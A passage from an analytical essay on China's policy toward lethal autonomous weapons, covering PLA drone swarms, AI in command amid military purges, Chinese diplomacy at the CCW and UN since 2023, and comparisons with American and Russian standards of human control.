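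The engineers have a good military reason to want this, since jamming is an obvious defence against a swarm. DroneXL (2026) reported in January on a 200-drone swarm from a Chinese military university. Researchers there told state television that their algorithm let drones plan their own routes and keep searching an area under interference. They were describing searches, though, and a drone that keeps searching without a link is much less worrying than one that keeps attacking.

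CETC is more modest in print. Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, summarises an article by the company's research institute, which warned that a spectacular swarm isn't necessarily effective and complained of hype in the industry. According to the institute, swarms of identical drones are mature but still struggle to detect small targets in cluttered surroundings and to adapt their tactics to an opponent. Mixed swarms of air, ground and sea vehicles are further off.

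The institute also listed "autonomous learning and evolution" among five core abilities of a swarm, and said fully autonomous evolution during operations was a frontier it had not yet reached. China's diplomats had listed evolution beyond human expectations as one of five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. One of the country's largest arms makers is working towards something close to that, but its swarms will probably stay outside China's proposed ban as long as it falls short.

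### AI and the officers Xi distrusts

Speed is one reason to give software a larger part in command, and another may be that China's leaders doubt their officers. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, and FPRI (2025), an American think tank, describes the PLA's AI-based war games and planning tools as a substitute for combat experience. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. The same three researchers went further in CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article. In Lim's summary, they argue that the leadership does not fully trust the chain of command and may turn to AI to compensate. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from the National Bureau of Asian Research, also raises the possibility that leaders would use AI in command to bypass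 disloyal officers.

The purges of 2026 made the idea more plausible. In January the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two senior PLA leaders with substantial operational experience. By August, the seven-seat Central Military Commission had two members left, Xi Jinping and a career discipline inspector who had never commanded troops in the field.

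Lim thinks Xi may be betting that AI can stand in for weak commanders, but doubts the bet will succeed. The military has never endorsed the idea, but that is weak evidence that Xi isn't making the bet. PLA writers have called commanders irreplaceable for years, and the newspaper contains almost no support for using AI to make up for weak ones. By Lim's own standard, though, silence in an official newspaper shows only what the institution permits people to write, and no editor there could print that Xi distrusts his generals. AI could also take over much of the work without anyone giving up the principle of human command, since an inexperienced commander can sign whatever the software recommends and still be, on paper, the person who decided.

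Lim's other objection is much better. Software that advises commanders depends on units' reports about their readiness, supplies and personnel. Officers who have seen their superiors purged have good reason to send good news upwards, and the software will then learn from false reports. The leadership knows that such reports exist, since its new disciplinary rules at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results". Lim counted 77 articles by PLA writers linking AI to data quality or similar problems in 2025, up from nine in 2018, but found none that connected bad military data with the fear that purges create.

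Lim points out that this objection does not apply to every use of AI. Software that relies mainly on sensor data, such as target recognition, depends far less on honest officers. The purges could therefore spoil the AI that advises generals but do little harm to the AI that picks out vehicles for a drone.

### Rules, training and legal reviews

None of this evidence covers what happens at the moment of an attack. Outsiders do not know the PLA's rules of engagement for weapons like Atlas, so they cannot tell whether an operator must approve each target or whether the swarm may keep attacking after it loses contact. Mako writes that some Chinese programmes reportedly keep a human in the loop for the final decision to attack, but names none.

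There is also no public evidence on whether PLA crews are taught how the recognition software tends to fail or practise rejecting its choices. Bode and Watts's conditions for real control would require both.

Legal reviews should come earlier, before a weapon reaches any crew. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires them. China ratified the protocol in 1983, and its National Defense Law affirms its duty to observe treaties. Mako finds, however, that China publishes no detailed review procedures of its own, although it criticized such reviews in 2016. Outsiders cannot tell whether lawyers reviewed Atlas, at what stage, or whether they had the power to demand changes.

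Mako concludes that China subordinates legal safeguards to rapid modernisation. China certainly has incentives to do this, but much of the evidence is an absence of documents, and a secret review can still be strict. The secrecy matters more once China sells the weapons. Dozens of states have received Chinese armed drones, and they take on legal responsibility for using them without being able to audit their built-in safeguards.

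## Chinese diplomacy since 2023 and whether there is a distinct Chinese model

Since 2023 China has kept its narrow definition and made its support for negotiating a treaty conditional on other states agreeing what the treaty should cover. It has also had chances to act on its words about human control in two UN votes, at a conference in Geneva and in a series of meetings with the United States. Its actions there are better evidence of its position than another position paper would be.

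### "When conditions are ripe"

Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, quotes a 2024 statement in which China backed a binding instrument only "when conditions are ripe". Mako interprets this condition as agreement among states on definitions and scope. In October 2025, China repeated the condition in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament.

China wants states to agree on which weapons a treaty would cover before they negotiate it. This seems reasonable, since diplomats can hardly regulate weapons they haven't identified, but scope is a large part of what states negotiate, so China is asking for much of the result before talks begin. Because the CCW works by consensus, any state that doesn't want a treaty can withhold its agreement and delay the talks indefinitely.

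According to Mako, 39 states asked in September 2025 for immediate negotiations based on the GGE's draft. On 6 November 2025, 156 states in the First Committee voted for a resolution calling for the GGE to finish its work before the CCW's Review Conference a year later. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained.

China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) reports that China called at the UN on 8 October 2026 for stronger multilateral arms control. Three weeks later, China again abstained when the First Committee voted on a resolution urging CCW members to move on to negotiating an instrument on LAWS. The vote was 163 in favour, five against (the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus) and nine abstentions, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site.

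The second abstention is harder to defend than the first, because the GGE had made progress on China's condition in the meantime. On 4 September 2026 it adopted a report that characterises LAWS as weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, with possibly fatal results. The report excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out the attack decide on the specific target and the timing. This characterisation is much closer to the Red Cross definition than to China's five features, and it would cover the recallable drone, the radar hunter and the frozen drone. The GGE decides by consensus, so China could have blocked the report but did not.

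China gave up less than it might seem by accepting a broad description of a weapon, because no ban depended on it. The International Committee of the Red Cross complained that the GGE had failed to agree on prohibitions or restrictions and had merely confirmed general principles of IHL. The GGE did list measures for complying with the law, such as limits on the types of target, the duration and the area of an attack, and protection against over-trusting the machine. It also wanted people to be able to stop a weapon as far as feasible. China's 2022 paper is stricter on this point, requiring that people be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time.

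China can fairly reply that states had agreed on a characterisation but not on the scope of the rules, which was the other half of its condition. But the seven countries that wanted the fastest negotiations (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) argued that delegates should settle the remaining points while negotiating instead of repeating the same discussion.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

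The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer, Peru's ambassador, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. The seven countries wanted 25 days and a draft in 2027. The United States wanted a non-binding document, which states could revise easily and apply without waiting for ratification. It argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

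Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that early in the week a clear majority backed a protocol by 2028. His newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group, but his account of the drafting is detailed. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text on the screen still called for states to negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

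The members therefore told the GGE to draw up an instrument by consensus, but did not decide whether it would be binding. The group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and its 2028 report is to recommend what legal status the instrument should have. 日本時事新聞 considers the new mandate a step forward because the previous one, from 2023, covered only elements of an instrument. But ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes a campaigner who called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years."

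China did not veto the final text, but the public record contains almost nothing else about how it acted. The Associated Press reported that activists blamed Russia and the United States, and Løvold blames the same two. Neither mentions any Chinese objection, and the conference's final document doesn't name the states that opposed stronger wording. The decisive drafting took place behind closed doors, where China may also have resisted, or may equally have been willing to accept "negotiate". Russia's refusal meant that China never had to reveal its position, which would have suited China if it had doubts about a treaty.

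### The defence ministry and the talks with Trump

China's clearest recent statement on human control came from its defence ministry on 11 March 2026. The ministry's spokesperson, Jiang Bin, answered a question about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI and had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran. He said that people must control all relevant weapon systems, and criticised "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026).

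Taken literally, that objection goes far beyond the ban China proposed. A drone that chooses whom to kill has this power even if it does not learn in flight and someone can recall it. But Jiang was criticising the United States, and did not announce any rule for the PLA.

The remark still fits poorly with a simple version of Qiao-Franco and Bode's argument, in which soldiers want autonomy and diplomats want restraint, because here the defence ministry spoke like the diplomats. But the ministry represents the armed forces in public and doesn't command them, so its spokesperson may have more in common with a delegate in Geneva than with an engineer building swarms.

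China and the United States agreed to some modest arrangements when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. The two countries will set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. These arrangements, reported in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), do not set a standard for weapons.

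On 19 November, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Bessent giving two different descriptions of the agreement. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The second version would permit almost anything in this debate, because it would be satisfied if a general ordered an offensive and a thousand drones then chose their own targets.

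The Chinese account is different. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, 杨 and 王 (2026) write that Xi said China and the United States should guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. They present this as Xi's view, and the agreement they report between the two sides is an action plan for a stable relationship. They don't mention military decisions.

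Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The agreement is Bessent's report of a conversation, and Xinhua's account doesn't support it. Bessent may have reported in good faith, since Xi's sentence is broad enough that an American in the room could have taken it to include military decisions, and Xi may have said more than Xinhua printed. The two governments can put such agreements in writing when both want to. After Xi met Joe Biden in November 2024, the White House wrote that both leaders had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

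### How China's standard compares with the American and Russian ones

A distinct Chinese model could mean that China demands something different of the people who use a weapon, has different reasons for keeping them involved, or has crews that work differently. There is too little evidence about Chinese crews to compare them with other countries' crews, but China's diplomatic wording is easier to compare.

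| | What people must be able to do | Who decides what is enough | A binding treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Keep the weapon under control and suspend it at any time | Each state, for "acceptable" weapons | Yes, when conditions are ripe |
| United States | Exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | The US military, under its own directive | No |
| Russia | Keep the weapon under control | Each state | No |

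The American phrase comes from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, cited here in its January 2023 version. "Judgment" differs from "control" because a commander can use judgment before launching a missile that nobody can recall, by considering where it will go and what it might hit. China's wording is harder to satisfy on paper, because it requires a person who can still intervene after launch. The directive does call for a weapon to stop, or to ask an operator, if it can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, but this relies on the weapon to detect the problem.

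In most other respects the Chinese standard resembles those of its rivals. According to Mako, Chinese delegates speak of "appropriate" human involvement in the weapons that would remain legal, and their use of the word is as flexible as that in the American directive. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control, and China's 2022 paper also left the measures for acceptable weapons to each state. Mako thinks the Chinese framing fits a person on the loop better than one in the loop, and American officials in Geneva defended their air-defence systems as examples of good practice on much the same basis.

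China has a firmer rule than the United States about stopping a weapon, but it has not published a procedure for enforcing it. The United States has published a review procedure. Its directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, with exemptions for some defensive systems. Those officials may approve too much, but outsiders at least know that their approval is required.

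China's support for a treaty is its clearest difference from the other two. That support is a view about law, and a state could combine it with almost any standard of human control.

### Sovereignty, the Party and the commander

China's reasons may be more distinctive than its wording. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson mapped the Chinese debate on the ethics of military AI using official, military and academic sources. Besides the strategic ambiguity discussed earlier, they identified two principles: ethics rests on state sovereignty, so no single moral standard applies to everyone, and human control means control led by the Communist Party.

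The first principle, sovereignty, explains China's wish to leave the details to each state. It is harder to reconcile with the treaty, since a treaty sets a shared standard, and China's diplomats often argue in universal terms. The objections in their 2016 paper are ones a European campaigner might have made. Jiang also used both kinds of argument, condemning the use of AI to violate other countries' sovereignty and warning in the same answer about lost accountability in war. The principle probably has more to do with who China thinks should judge a weapon than with how they should decide.

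Party-led control would be a distinctive idea because it changes who the "human" in human control is. Western armies also answer to political leaders, but the PLA belongs to a party. Lim found that arguments about operations and responsibility far outnumber arguments from Party control in the army's newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, which suggests that Party control is not the main reason for keeping people in command.

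The two findings can both be true. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson used a wider range of sources, and Lim's counts miss what writers take for granted, such as the Party's command of the army, which nobody at the *PLA Daily* needs to argue for. But Lim's result suggests that the Party principle explains who has authority over the commander, while officers use different arguments for why a commander should decide rather than a machine.

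The two arguments have different implications for weapons. An officer who says that only a person can bear responsibility for killing has a reason to keep a person near the decision, but a Party that wants obedience does not. Software that carries out the leadership's orders exactly might suit the Party better than an officer it distrusts, and the leadership could call the result human control because humans at the top gave the orders.

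### Three explanations of the same position

The main rival explanations agree about more than their tone suggests. Mako argues that the narrow ban is comfortable for China and carries little risk, because it leaves room for the supervised autonomy China is developing. That argument is mostly about the text's effect, while Qiao-Franco and Bode's work on competing practices helps explain how such a text might come about, as a compromise that protects supervised autonomy. Even Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, who see ambiguity as strategic, found Chinese actors debating how to govern military AI. Vague wording can be useful abroad and also be the only wording everyone at home will accept.

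Mako differs from Qiao-Franco and Bode on what could change China's position. Mako expects it to change only under outside pressure, and sees none coming. If Qiao-Franco and Bode are right, a shift among Chinese actors could change it, for instance if officials who worry about safety gained influence over those who worry about growth.

So far events support Mako's March 2026 prediction that China would repeat familiar themes and that the GGE would manage small changes to its text. China then joined the consensus on the September report and abstained in October, as it had the year before. This stability is compatible with the idea of competing practices, since evenly matched practices can keep China's position unchanged for years. But it makes the idea less useful for prediction, unless someone can say in advance which shift inside China would change the delegation's position.

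### Is China sincere?

There is a decent case that China's position is sincere. China has raised the same worries about machines and killing since 2016, and the *PLA Daily* tells its military readers that the commander decides, which is an unlikely place for a campaign aimed at foreigners. China abstained on resolutions that the United States and Russia opposed. It also has a respectable reason to prefer the CCW. A protocol binds only the states that join, so a treaty without the United States would restrain China but not the American weapons it fears. 日本時事新聞 makes the same argument for Japan, which would be bound while its neighbours were not, and the argument does not imply bad faith in either case.

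The case for seeing China's diplomacy as tactical starts with how little its position requires of it. China promises to negotiate when everyone agrees on the subject, but two of the most powerful members oppose any binding treaty, so it does not have to act on that promise yet. When 163 states voted to begin negotiations, China abstained. It has offered to give up only weapons that hardly anyone would want. Jiang's strongest remarks about algorithms and death came in reply to a question about American behaviour.

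The case that China's position is tactical is stronger on the treaty, where China has passed up opportunities to act, than on human control itself. Generals everywhere dislike weapons they can't stop, and China has no obvious interest in losing command of its own drones. It could sincerely want to keep control of its weapons and still not want foreigners to define what control means.

China could offer some evidence of its sincerity regardless of how Russia votes or whether conditions are ripe. It could publish how its lawyers review new weapons, or declare that the PLA will not field a swarm that keeps attacking after its operators lose contact. That declaration would only apply the 2022 paper's rule on suspension to weapons that China already builds.
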